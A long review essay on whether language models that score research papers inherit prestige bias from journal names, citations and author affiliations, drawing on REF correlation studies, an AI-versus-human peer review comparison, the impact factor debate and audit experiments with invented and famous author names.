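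The model reproduced much of an official ranking from abstracts, but its scores also agreed closely with citation rates. The correlation was positive in all 25 fields and at least 0.75 in 15 of them. This may be because good journals publish good papers, which attract citations and which ChatGPT also rates highly. Or ChatGPT may have learned to give high scores to the kind of abstract that highly cited journals publish. The national rankings can't show which explanation is right because, as Thelwall and Kousha acknowledge, impact factors probably influenced the people who compiled those rankings.

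A committee that credited a paper with its journal's quality factor would be judging the article by its journal, which DORA objects to, even if no citations had gone into the factor. Thelwall and Kousha acknowledge that journal indicators are acceptable substitutes for article quality in only a few settings.

### The exception in clinical medicine

If models had simply learned to copy citation norms, clinical medicine would be a natural place to see it, because the field has some of the world's most famous and most cited journals. In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) scored 9,872 articles from this REF field with ChatGPT 4o-mini. They averaged these scores by journal, along with the departmental REF grades and citation rates adjusted for field and year.

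| Correlation between | 100 journals with the most articles | All 767 journals |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores and REF scores | 0.495 | 0.152 |
| Model scores and citation rates | −0.148 | 0.037 |
| REF scores and citation rates | 0.288 | 0.149 |

Among the 100 largest journals, ChatGPT's scores agreed fairly well with REF scores but had a slight negative correlation with citation rates. That correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it does not show that ChatGPT marks down highly cited medical journals in general. But a model copying citation norms should have produced a clearly positive correlation. *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, four of the most prestigious journals in medicine, all had high citation rates and low ChatGPT scores.

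A rough check using the three correlations suggests that citations do not explain the model's agreement with the REF. The correlation between two things after allowing for a third is (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)). With citation rates as the third thing, it comes to about 0.57 for the 100 journals, slightly higher than the original 0.495. For all 767 journals it is about 0.15, practically unchanged.

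This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the simplest version of the inheritance argument. Thelwall and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a fault in the model. They see no reason to think that the *New England Journal* publishes weak research, and the panels evidently didn't think so either. The University of Leicester had the highest REF average in the field and published most often in the *New England Journal* and *The Lancet*, but the model ranked it sixth from the bottom. It ranked Warwick, which had the second-lowest REF average and published most often in the biology journal *eLife*, second from the top.

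Thelwall and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the famous medical journals require dry, factual abstracts that only report a result, while *eLife* lets authors explain why a finding is new and important. A panel member can read the rest of the article and judge its importance, but the model has only the abstract. The second is that the model may undervalue research that directly affects patients. A doctor doesn't need an abstract to explain that avoiding a harmful drug combination saves lives, and repeating a trial in a new population can be valuable without being original. Many of the lowest-scoring articles reported that a treatment had failed, which other doctors often need to know.

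They also tried to correct the fault by revising the prompt. They told the model to be a "draconian" assessor, allowed half points, and added that research directly affecting human health is particularly valuable. Average scores fell slightly, but the correlation between single articles' scores and departmental grades also fell, from 0.134 to 0.117. Because the prompt changed in several ways at once, the test can't isolate the effect of the sentence about health. But it suggests that stating a standard in the prompt may not be enough to make a model apply it well.

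The low scores for *The Lancet* are some evidence that the model doesn't defer to famous journals. But they seem to come from how the abstracts are written, which counts against the claim that the model judges research quality.

### Reviews of whole manuscripts

All these scoring studies used models that are now old, and the studies with the largest samples showed the models only abstracts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, gave a much stronger model the whole paper and asked for a review instead of a grade. The human reviews used for comparison were unusually good. They came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on anonymised drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

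Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 manuscripts, once with only the instructions given to the human experts and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. A model from another company, GPT-5.5, then compared each AI review with its human counterpart, in both orders. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, and that its choice in the other two changed with the order. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that when the judge also received the manuscript in a later check, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never preferred the human one in both orders.

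A model might rate AI reviews higher only because of their style. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and among reviews of similar length. They also asked three former journal editors to compare ten pairs each without knowing which review was which. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews were also more accurate. EconoTimes reports that a check of individual claims against the manuscripts counted 57 of 1,039 assessments as errors for the AI reviews without web search (5.5%) and 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%).

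Erz (2026) collects several criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a model generated the dimensions on which it later judged the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. EconoTimes notes that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review seemed more useful but not which was right. The count of errors partly answers that objection.

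Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two of them. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The team behind CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool, had expert scientists judge every point in each review, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

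Even with these reservations, the Harvard study makes it hard to argue that models can only guess from surface features. A model that makes a third as many false claims about a manuscript as a well-paid expert is getting a lot of information from the text. Assessors who want to judge papers by their content can use the output of current models as a starting point.

The study provides much less evidence about which standard a model would apply when ranking papers. The service told its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suited a particular journal. The manuscripts were anonymous and unpublished, so neither Claude nor the human experts could be swayed by a journal name or citation count. Good comments also don't guarantee a fair verdict, since a referee can criticize a paper accurately and still judge it more leniently because it came from a famous laboratory. King and Worthington didn't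 test anything like the fellowship case, where the officer needs to rank 600 applicants whose files list the journals they published in.

### Agreement with experts and shared bias

The scoring studies test rankings, but only by measuring agreement with experts, who may themselves favor prestigious journals. REF assessors grade published articles, so they can see the journal, and the survey of biologists suggests that many assessors take it into account. Agreement between a model's scores and the panels' could therefore reflect quality, prestige, or both.

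A shared bias unrelated to quality could produce the whole correlation. Suppose the experts and the model both give higher scores to papers on fashionable topics, and their scores have nothing else in common. If each set of scores has a correlation of 0.65 with how fashionable the topic is, the two sets will have a correlation of 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, with each other, which is the pooled result for the 107,212 articles. This is an extreme case and surely not what happened, but the correlation alone can't rule it out.

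When the journal's name is hidden, a model could still share a preference for prestigious journals, because they favour certain topics, methods and ways of writing that are visible in the text. Thelwall and colleagues found that phrases like "here we show that" were much more common in the medical abstracts that ChatGPT scored highly, and they think the phrase is typical of prestigious journals. A model could score such abstracts highly because the work is better, or because it has learned that papers written this way tend to win praise.

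Departmental averages make the problem worse because they reflect a department's research specialities, funding and choice of what to submit, as well as the merit of individual articles. A model that had only learned which topics strong departments work on would score quite well on Thelwall's main test. The clinical medicine figures make citations an unlikely source of the agreement in that field, and the H1 Connect papers largely rule out the journal as a source, but neither rules out topic or style.

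Replacing the departmental averages with real article scores would make the measurement more precise, but it wouldn't separate quality from reputation. It would be more useful to test models on cases where the two differ for a known reason. One such case is a paper with a serious flaw that its abstract doesn't reveal. ChatGPT 4o-mini did badly on these in the test with retracted studies, though a stronger model with the full text might do better. Another is the same paper presented under two different authors' names.

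In ordinary cases, it may be impossible to separate a paper's quality completely from signs of prestige. If strict refereeing at a famous journal keeps out weak work, an expert who trusts the journal and a model that gives higher ratings to abstracts in its style are both responding partly to quality.

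## Whether prestige is fair evidence, and whether any score can stand for quality

The officer in the fellowship case could defend a model that ranks the *Nature* author higher. *Nature* rejects most submissions and its referees read a paper closely, whereas the model has only a short proposal and a list of publications. On this view, a journal's name is evidence about quality, and an assessor who ignores it makes worse decisions. Others object to the ranking however well the model reads, because they think quality consists of several things and that people should decide how much each matters.

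### The argument over single articles

Most specialists in research metrics consider it a mistake to judge an article by its journal's impact factor, usually because citations are so unevenly distributed among a journal's papers. Curry (2012), in *Sick of impact factors*, reports that about 15% of a journal's papers typically receive half its citations, and concludes that the other 85% have fewer than the average. That conclusion doesn't follow. If citations have the skewed, roughly lognormal distribution that studies usually find, about 30% of the papers would be above average. The objection still holds, because most papers would be below average.

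Waltman and Traag (2021), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, answer that the uneven spread of citations within a journal shows only that the impact factor is a poor guide to how often an article is cited. It would be a poor guide to the article's value only if citations closely reflected value, or if the journal's articles differed greatly in value.

Their example has 200 articles, 100 of which are high-value. Journal A published 80 of the high-value articles and 20 of the others, and journal B published the rest. A committee that picks every article in A gets 80 high-value articles out of 100. If 90% of high-value articles and 10% of the others become highly cited, a committee that picks the highly cited articles does better, with 90. But if those figures are 70% and 30%, picking by citations gets only 70, and the journal's name is the better guide.

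Citations could be equally uneven whether or not the articles in a journal differ in value. If the articles do differ, the journal's average is a poor guide to any one of them. If they are similar in value, the differences in citations come from luck and the tendency of cited papers to attract more citations. These errors largely cancel out over a whole journal, so its average would be a good guide to each article.

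Waltman and Traag also simulated 2,000 articles in 20 journals. Authors tried the most prestigious journal first and moved down the list after each rejection. Referees judged each article's value with some error. When refereeing was at least moderately accurate and citations were at least moderately inaccurate, the impact factor identified the best 10% of articles more reliably than citation counts did. A weighted average of the two usually did better than either.

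They first posted the argument in March 2017, and specialists responded on a mailing list the same month. Leydesdorff (2017) pointed out that the argument assumes articles in one journal have similar value. Leydesdorff also defended another objection, the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about a member from facts about its group. A journal's average may predict an article's value, but the prediction works in some cases and fails in others, and the assessor can't control which.

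David Wojick offered a different defence of the impact factor, arguing that journals with high impact factors reject most submissions, so every article they publish has survived a lot of individual scrutiny. Wilson (2017) objected that editors at such journals reject many papers without being qualified to referee them in detail. This matters more for interpreting rejections than acceptances, since accepted papers normally go through referees as well.

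Waltman and Traag's 2017 preprint concluded that there were no convincing statistical objections to using the impact factor to assess single articles. The final version still rejects the usual statistical arguments, but adds that statistics alone can't decide whether the practice is justified. Many critics had complained that the simulation was unrealistic. Waltman and Traag agree, but reply that this doesn't make the argument from uneven citations valid. They are right about the logic, but it doesn't settle how much we can learn about an article from its journal's name.

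*In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared REF assessors' provisional scores for 96,031 articles with the average citation rates of the journals that published them. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across 27 broad fields, so a journal's citation rate was nearly always of some use in predicting an article's score, but never a strong guide. Even these correlations may be too high, because a journal's reputation may have influenced some assessors, although the REF told them to ignore it.

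Thelwall and colleagues think the results support DORA's advice not to use the impact factor as a stand-in for an article's quality. They also think it is reasonable to consider journal citation rates when assessors lack the time, expertise or impartiality to evaluate each article. An eight-person panel with 18,000 papers, for example, does not have time to evaluate each one.

### How much a journal name should count

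Suppose that papers in journal A average 60 in quality on some scale and papers in journal B average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each (about two-thirds of a journal's papers are then within 10 points of its average). A reader gives a paper a score of 60, but the reader's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of the paper's quality is an average of the reader's score and the journal's average, weighted by how reliable each is:

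estimate = (s²x + e²m) / (s² + e²)

Here *x* is the reader's score, *m* is the journal's average, *s* is the spread of quality within the journal, and *e* is the reader's typical error. Since *s* and *e* are both 10, the score and the journal's average count equally. The estimate is 60 if the paper came from A and 55 if it came from B, because papers as good as 60 are rarer in B and a score of 60 there is more likely to be an overestimate. More accurate readers should adjust their scores less toward the journal's average.

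| Reader's error | Estimate for a paper from A | Estimate for a paper from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 10 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 59.6 | 0.4 |

The better an assessor reads a paper, the less the journal name should count. An assessor who compared a random paper from journal A with a random paper from journal B, and always preferred the one from A without reading either, would be wrong about 24% of the time.

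The example also assumes a strong link between journal and quality. If half the papers come from each journal, the correlation between the two is about 0.45, slightly above the highest that Thelwall and colleagues found in any broad field. A correlation of 0.11 would put the two journals' averages only about 2 points apart, and a reader with an error of 10 should then adjust the estimate by about 1 point for the journal. This comparison is rough, because errors in the REF scores lower the measured correlations.

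A language model that sees only an abstract probably resembles the reader with the large error. A strong model with the full paper should make smaller errors and has less reason to use the name. In the fellowship case the model sees only a list of papers, so the journal names are some of the best evidence it has, but the foundation could give it the papers themselves. Using prestige as evidence is easiest to defend when nobody can read the work, and current models can read a great deal of it.

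This suggests a way to test whether a model uses a journal's name as evidence of quality or simply adds points for it. If the name serves as evidence, it should affect the score a lot when the model has only the title, less when it has the abstract, and very little when it has the full text. If *Nature* adds the same half point in all three cases, the model isn't using the name as evidence.

### Counting prestige twice

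The formula assumes that the reader ignored the journal. Suppose the reader knew the paper came from B and had already lowered the score from 60 to 55. An officer who treats the 55 as an independent score and makes the same correction gets 52.5. The gap between this paper and an identical one from A grows from 5 points to 7.5, although nobody has learned anything about either paper.

With a language model, the first correction may be hard to see, because it could come from the style of an abstract instead of the journal's name. An institution that then adds points for the journal would count the same signal twice.

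The journal averages can have the same problem, because someone has to estimate them. In *Judging a book by its cover*, Selby and Firth (2023) used the published results of the 2014 REF to calculate the journal scores that would best reproduce departments' grades from journals alone. They found a strong relationship between journals and grades in all four fields they studied: economics, mathematics, physics and chemistry. If the panels had paid attention to journal names, these scores would partly measure the panels' respect for prestige, and using them to correct new readings would be circular.

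But the panels considered more than the journal, since the strongest departments did better than the journal scores predicted and the weakest did worse. Selby and Firth infer that panels could tell the best papers in a journal from the ordinary ones, and that strong departments wrote more of the best ones. Panels that favoured famous universities would have produced the same pattern, so the result doesn't rule out that bias. Grading by journal alone would have redistributed about 9% of the research money at stake in mathematics, 7% in physics and 6% in chemistry, at the expense of the strongest departments.

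### Evidence that is informative but unfair

Reformers can accept this arithmetic and still object to using the journal. Suppose a paper needs an estimate of at least 58 to win funding, and two papers, one from each journal, both have a true quality of 60. If the reader's error is 10, the paper from A needs a score of at least 56 and has a 66% chance of getting it. The paper from B needs at least 66 and has a 27% chance. The estimates are as accurate as the evidence allows, but the paper from B is less likely to win funding because other people's papers in that journal tend to be weaker. If the reader's error is 2, the chances rise to 85% and 80%, so better reading makes the decisions fairer as well as more accurate.

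The reformers also worry about what researchers do once they know the rule. If a paper in A is worth 5 extra points, authors will spend time trying to get into A and will choose topics that its editors like. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that a focus on journal impact pushes academics away from locally relevant research and undervalues less cited specialties. They also describe a feedback loop in which authors send their best work to the journals with the highest impact factors because assessors reward it. Journal impact is therefore informative partly because assessors use it, and it could become less informative if they stopped.

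Waltman and Traag share the concern about incentives. For this reason, they think using the impact factor to assess single articles often seems highly problematic, even where it makes statistical sense. But they expect article-level indicators to have similar effects if they become equally dominant. A language model's quality score would be such an indicator, so removing journal names from the prompt wouldn't solve the incentive problem.

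### Quality as several things

The discussion so far assumes that quality is a single number, which readers estimate with more or less error. This leaves out disagreement about what to value. In the survey of biologists, how much people cared about the credibility of research had little connection with how much they cared about its impact.

Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes an explainer by Ben Steyn, co-head of the UK Metascience Unit, a publicly funded team that studies how science is organised and assessed. Steyn argues that peer review is subjective, slow and expensive, and that citations are a poor proxy for quality. But Steyn also argues that giving a paper to a language model without detailed instructions "risks abdicating responsibility and accountability", because words for research virtues are ambiguous.

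Steyn would rather have a set of separate indicators, each tested for a particular task. The unit has supported work on measuring novelty and wants to do the same for qualities such as rigour and impact. Science|Business reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, has a £3 million fund for developing and validating new indicators.

Separate indicators show the trade-offs between proposals, but people still have to decide how much weight to give each indicator, and more accurate indicators wouldn't reveal which weights are right. Suppose one proposal scores 9 for novelty and 5 for rigour, and another scores 5 for novelty and 9 for rigour. The first wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if novelty counts for 60% of the total and rigour for 40%, and the second wins by the same margin if those weights are swapped.

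Steyn calls value judgments about research quality "perhaps the most important task that ought to remain human-driven". One project the unit supports has philosophers of science consider who should set the weights and whether automated assessment is less justified in the arts and humanities. Steyn also stresses that the unit's job is to build evidence, and that no one, including UKRI, has committed to using the indicators.

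Measurement may be harder to separate from value judgments than this plan suggests. To test an indicator of rigour, somebody has to decide which papers are rigorous, and expert scores may already reflect a preference for famous journals. A funder that adds up the basket of indicators to rank 600 applications also reduces each application to a single number again.

Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, quotes the science writer Nicola Jones's warning that qualities such as innovation and novelty are hard to define, especially with a number. Jones also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several indicators are probably harder to game than one, but applicants will learn which one counts most.

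A more modest proposal is to have AI gather evidence and leave the judgment to assessors. Julia Priess-Buchheit and Nicolaus Wilder (2026), in *AI and Open Science*, suggest portfolios that link a dataset to documented reuse, or that show software and replication work missing from a publication list. They write that replacing journal-based proxies with opaque AI rankings "would not constitute reform", and want researchers to be able to correct errors and challenge assessments. They also warn that the richer evidence could become a new set of proxies.

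A weakness of leaving the judgment to people is that they also use prestige, as many of the biologists in the survey did. A panel that never writes down its weights may give a famous journal more influence than any published formula would. A basket of measures with explicit weights at least lets applicants see and dispute them.

### Readiness mistaken for merit

Better reading wouldn't correct every bias in assessment. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher studying how well AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. Nobody has built a suitable dataset or agreed on how to measure success, and no news organisation has signed up as a partner, so the first year might go into making the research possible. A second researcher wants to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A grant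 panel would have good reason to think the second project is more likely to succeed. But if panels keep choosing whichever project is readier, the small language may never get the groundwork that would make research on it competitive.

The signs of readiness are in the proposal itself, so blinding doesn't remove them, and neither applicant needs to mention a famous journal or university for them to appear. In the example with two journals, better reading reduced the influence of prestige, but here it would only increase the model's confidence that the second project is readier.

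Trattner and LaRosa think applicants' use of AI could make this worse. Panels can learn less about an applicant from polished prose now that a model can write it, so they may give more weight to preliminary data, established collaborations and a record of delivering results. Earlier funding helps produce all of these.

A 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared applicants for Dutch early-career grants whose nearly identical review scores put them just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding, partly because those just below it applied less often. The study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the advantage, so the advantage is a clear case of the Matthew effect, in which past success brings further success. The study covers only one country, but it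 suggests that a funding record partly reflects whether someone once scored just above or just below a cutoff.

Trattner and LaRosa accept that funders should consider experience and must establish whether an applicant can do the work. They propose limited preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they argue that experts can establish whether a method is credible, but expertise alone can't show whether the current distribution of research attention is worth preserving. The OECD has a similar concern about high-risk research, which assessors often undervalue because they lack suitable indicators for it.

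Preparation grants would cost money that could go to projects ready to start, and some would lead nowhere. A funder has to decide whether to accept that by considering all the projects it supports, so a score for a single application can't settle the question. The funder could still ask a model to rate the importance of the research question and the readiness of the project separately, then decide how to combine the ratings. This would help only if the model can judge each without being influenced by the other.

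### Factual questions in dispute

No experiment can determine whether it is acceptable for an author to lose marks because of other papers in the same journal. But people also disagree on at least six questions of fact when they argue that models inherit prestige norms, that models can judge a paper by reading it, that prestige is fair evidence, or that quality is plural and people must define it.

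1. Does a famous journal, author or university change a model's verdict on the same work? If models inherit and apply prestige norms, it should. If they judge by reading, it should make little or no difference when they have the text.
2. Does any such effect shrink as the model gets more to read? It should if the model uses the name as evidence. An effect of the same size beside a full paper would be hard to defend in that way.
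3. How much better are papers in prestigious journals when the judges don't know where they appeared? Waltman and Traag note that the REF can't settle this, because its assessors could know the journal and the citation counts. If the difference is small, journal names are poor evidence even for a reader who has little else.
4. Do a model's scores still follow prestige when it can't see any names? If they do so through topic and style, more than quality explains, then blinding is not enough, and adding journal information would count prestige twice.
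5. Do experts disagree about papers because they make mistakes or because they value different things? Averaging more scores reduces the effect of mistakes but doesn't resolve differences in values. If quality is plural, good indicators of novelty, rigour and importance should often rank the same papers differently.
6. How do researchers change their work when they know that a model will score it? A score that agrees well with experts today could become much less informative once authors write for the model.

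## Does a famous name or institution change a model's verdict on the same paper?

In most published audit experiments, a famous name or institution does change the model's verdict, though often not by much. Attaching a better-known university to an invented author usually raises the model's scores slightly. A real, famous author's name or a long publication record tends to have a larger effect.

### Ten papers with invented authors

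*Prestige over merit*, by Howell, Wang and colleagues, is the largest of these experiments and the easiest to overestimate. The researchers took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), four in the physical sciences, three in biology and three in the social sciences. They replaced the real authors with one of 40 invented names at one of four American universities, two elite and two less prestigious.

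OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini first acted as a journal editor, scoring the paper out of 100 and deciding whether to reject it without review. It then acted as a specialist reviewer, scoring the paper again, writing comments and recommending whether to reject it. The study ran each of these five stages 50 times for every combination of paper, name and university. Including a small blinded control, this produced 400,500 outputs.

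As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection 6.9% of the time when the author came from a less prestigious university and 6.4% when the author came from an elite one, with average scores of 72.0 and 72.4. As an editor, it gave average scores of 81.7 and 82.5, and its rejection rate was 10% whatever the university. Because there were only ten papers, this constant rate suggests that the model rejected one paper nearly every time and the other nine hardly ever. Differences by the author's gender and race were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

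The half-point gap in rejections came almost entirely from the three biology papers among the ten, where it was 1.6 points (1.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5). In the other fields it was close to zero. Howell and colleagues suggest that biology depends more on well-equipped laboratories, so a university's name is better evidence of what its researchers can do. That may be true, but three papers are too few to establish a difference between fields, and a single borderline paper could have produced the difference seen here.

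Their most prominent result is that showing any author cut the reviewer's rejections by about a quarter, from 6.7% to 5.0%. Those figures come from a regression, while the raw averages in the supplement are 8.2% without an author and 6.7% with one. The blinded control had only 500 outputs at this stage, so 8.2% is 41 rejections, and 6.7% would have been about 34. That difference is not statistically significant in a simple test (p = 0.22). The result for prestige is more reliable because it compares two groups of about 40,000 outputs, but the effect is half a percentage point, much smaller than the paper's title suggests.

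Howell and colleagues also looked for a cause by having a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. Authors at elite universities got 39 publications on average, and the others got 15. However, the prompt labelled each university as high or low prestige and asked for a realistic CV, so the model was partly following the label. A different model had reviewed the papers. The CVs show that a model associates prestige with productivity, but not that this association lowered anyone's score.

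### Universities, seniority and publication records

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, used more papers and more models. They took 252 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models read each full paper and rated it from 1 to 10. Each time, the paper listed one invented author at one of 16 universities, eight highly ranked and eight lower ranked. The researchers then compared each paper's ratings under each highly ranked university with its ratings under each lower-ranked one.

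Most comparisons were ties. These are the results of five of the models on the accepted papers:

| Model | Higher rating with highly ranked university | Higher rating with lower-ranked university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

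All nine models tended to favour the highly ranked universities. Some of this preference may reflect the country rather than the university's standing. Four of the lower-ranked universities are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam, none of the highly ranked ones is in those countries, and the authors' names changed to match the country.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that whole-number ratings hide a stronger preference. For the seven models that allowed it, they calculated a "soft" rating, Σ *r* × P(*r*), which is the average of the possible ratings *r*, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's whole-number rating was higher for the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons, but its soft rating was higher in 68.6%. They conclude that tuning may mask a model's preferences without removing them.

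The 68.6% is how often one rating was higher than the other, regardless of the size of the gap. Suppose a model gives a paper a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, for a soft rating of 6.40. If a better university changes the chances to 59% and 41%, the soft rating rises to 6.41, and the comparison counts as a higher rating for the better university. The result is good evidence of a consistent lean, but the lean could be tiny.

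Even a small bias in ratings can change the outcome for a paper near the cutoff. To test this, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold based on ICLR's real acceptance rate and checked which papers crossed it when they added an author from a highly ranked or lower-ranked university. In Gemini's ratings, 21 of the 126 rejected papers rose above the threshold with a highly ranked university, compared with 13 with a lower-ranked one. Among the accepted papers, 13 fell below it with a highly ranked university and 22 with a lower-ranked one. The university's rank therefore made a difference of eight papers in the rejected group and nine in the accepted group.

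QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the threshold when the author came from a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when the author came from a lower-ranked one. Most of the change therefore came from adding an author at all, and only about 4 points came from the university's rank. Without the lower-ranked university for comparison, the full 21.4% could be mistaken for an effect of prestige.

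Signs of a successful career usually had more influence than the author's university. In over a quarter of comparisons, and sometimes in nearly half, several models, including Gemini and GPT-4o Mini, rated the accepted papers higher when the author was a senior principal investigator rather than an undergraduate. Each model preferred an author with 100 papers in top venues in at least 20% of comparisons with an author who had none, and rarely preferred the author with none. Few real submissions would differ this much, but the results matter for the fellowship case, where the officer gives the model this kind of information. Gender had smaller effects, and their direction varied by model.

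Some written reviews openly mentioned the university. Gemini listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because of "potential resource constraints", and another review called the authors' Carnegie Mellon affiliation "a good sign". A few instead gave an author from a little-known university the benefit of the doubt.

### Famous economists

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, used the names of real economists, who, unlike invented authors, have reputations apart from their university's. They began with 30 papers, nine each from top, middling and low-ranked economics journals and three written by an AI. They made 9,030 versions by changing the author and university, and GPT-4o-mini evaluated each version three times, giving 27,090 evaluations.

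One question was how likely the paper was to get past the editor of a top-five economics journal, on a scale from 0 to 10. A Harvard affiliation raised the score by 0.21 compared with no affiliation, and a top-ranked economist's name raised it by 0.38 compared with a lower-ranked economist's. Papers that had appeared in top-five journals scored only about 0.16 higher than papers from middling journals. A famous name therefore raised the score by more than the gap between these two groups of papers, partly because the model could hardly tell the groups apart.

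An affiliation with Harvard, MIT or the London School of Economics made the model about 2 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting a paper as is or with very minor changes. It also raised the model's predictions of citations, grants, tenure and Nobel Prizes.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues then tried a longer prompt that described what top journals look for and said that papers by well-known authors or from prestigious institutions are "more likely to receive attention and scrutiny" in review. Harvard and MIT kept their 2-point advantage. The researchers treat the added sentence as an implicit instruction not to reward fame before checking the work, but a model could just as easily take it to mean that fame deserves attention. This is some evidence that vague warnings don't help, but it doesn't test a direct instruction to ignore names, like the one DORA's guide for funders recommends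 for human reviewers.

A revised version of the study, released a few months later under the same title, used 330 papers from 110 journals and four models, with 27 versions of each paper (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025). On a six-point scale from rejection to acceptance, GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher when it carried the name of a top male economist than when it carried no name. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 also favoured famous authors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The three models that favoured famous authors rated papers lower under a top woman's name than under a top man's. All four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard.

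Papers with random author names showed no detectable difference from anonymous papers. In the first version, anonymous papers did clearly worse than named ones, but only 30 papers were anonymous. The revised result is more reliable and is another reason to doubt that simply showing an author's name cuts rejections by a quarter.

### How much the same model's scores change

The *PNAS* experiment and both economics experiments used GPT-4o-mini, so differences between models can't explain why their results differ. Their scales differ too, but each score change can be converted into a change in a paper's chance of going forward. If scores follow a bell curve and only the top 10% go forward, a label that raises a score by *d* standard deviations changes a typical paper's chance from 10% to 1 − Φ(1.28 − *d*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

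| Change of label | Change in score | In standard deviations | Chance of reaching the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite instead of less prestigious university, *PNAS* papers | 0.4 out of 100 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Harvard instead of no affiliation, first economics version | 0.21 out of 10 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Top-ranked instead of lower-ranked economist, first economics version | 0.38 out of 10 | 0.2 | 14% |
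| Top male economist instead of no name, revised economics version | 0.39 on a six-point scale | 0.67 | 27% |

The last figure is probably too high, because its standard deviation comes from averages of three ratings, which vary less than the single ratings used in the experiment. The two middle figures may be too low for a journal that receives mostly decent papers, because the first version included some very weak papers, which spread out the scores. Even so, the famous economists clearly had more influence than the universities attached to invented authors. In the fellowship case, where the panel reads the top 60 of 600 applications, an advantage of 0.05 standard deviations would hardly matter, but one of 0.5 would more than double an applicant's chance of being read.

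### Studies that found little or no effect

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the models it tested had no affiliation bias. The researchers gave five open models 200 papers on organ transplantation and asked them to guess which quarter of the journal rankings each paper had come from. Each model judged every paper with no affiliation listed, with the US National Institutes of Health listed, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute listed. No model's guesses changed by a statistically significant amount, though two came close. One of them, Qwen 2.5, put slightly more papers in the bottom quarter when they carried the prestigious label.

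This result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. The models chose the correct quarter 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They placed most papers in the second or third quarter, so a small change in a model's assessment would rarely change its answer. Walter Reed is also well known in American medicine, so the difference in prestige may have been small.

The test was also not sensitive enough to detect effects of the size that other studies report. Llama 3.3 put 48 of the 200 papers in the top quarter with the NIH label, 41 with the Walter Reed label and 37 with no label. These differences might reflect a real preference of a few percentage points or just chance. With 200 papers per label, a test that treats the groups as separate samples will usually miss a difference smaller than about 11 points. Comparing the results for the same paper under different labels would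 have been more sensitive.

Shen and colleagues also describe an experiment by von Wedel and colleagues (2024), who combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject them. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher- and lower-tier institutions, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers. Both figures are gaps in acceptance rates, but they come from different abstracts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

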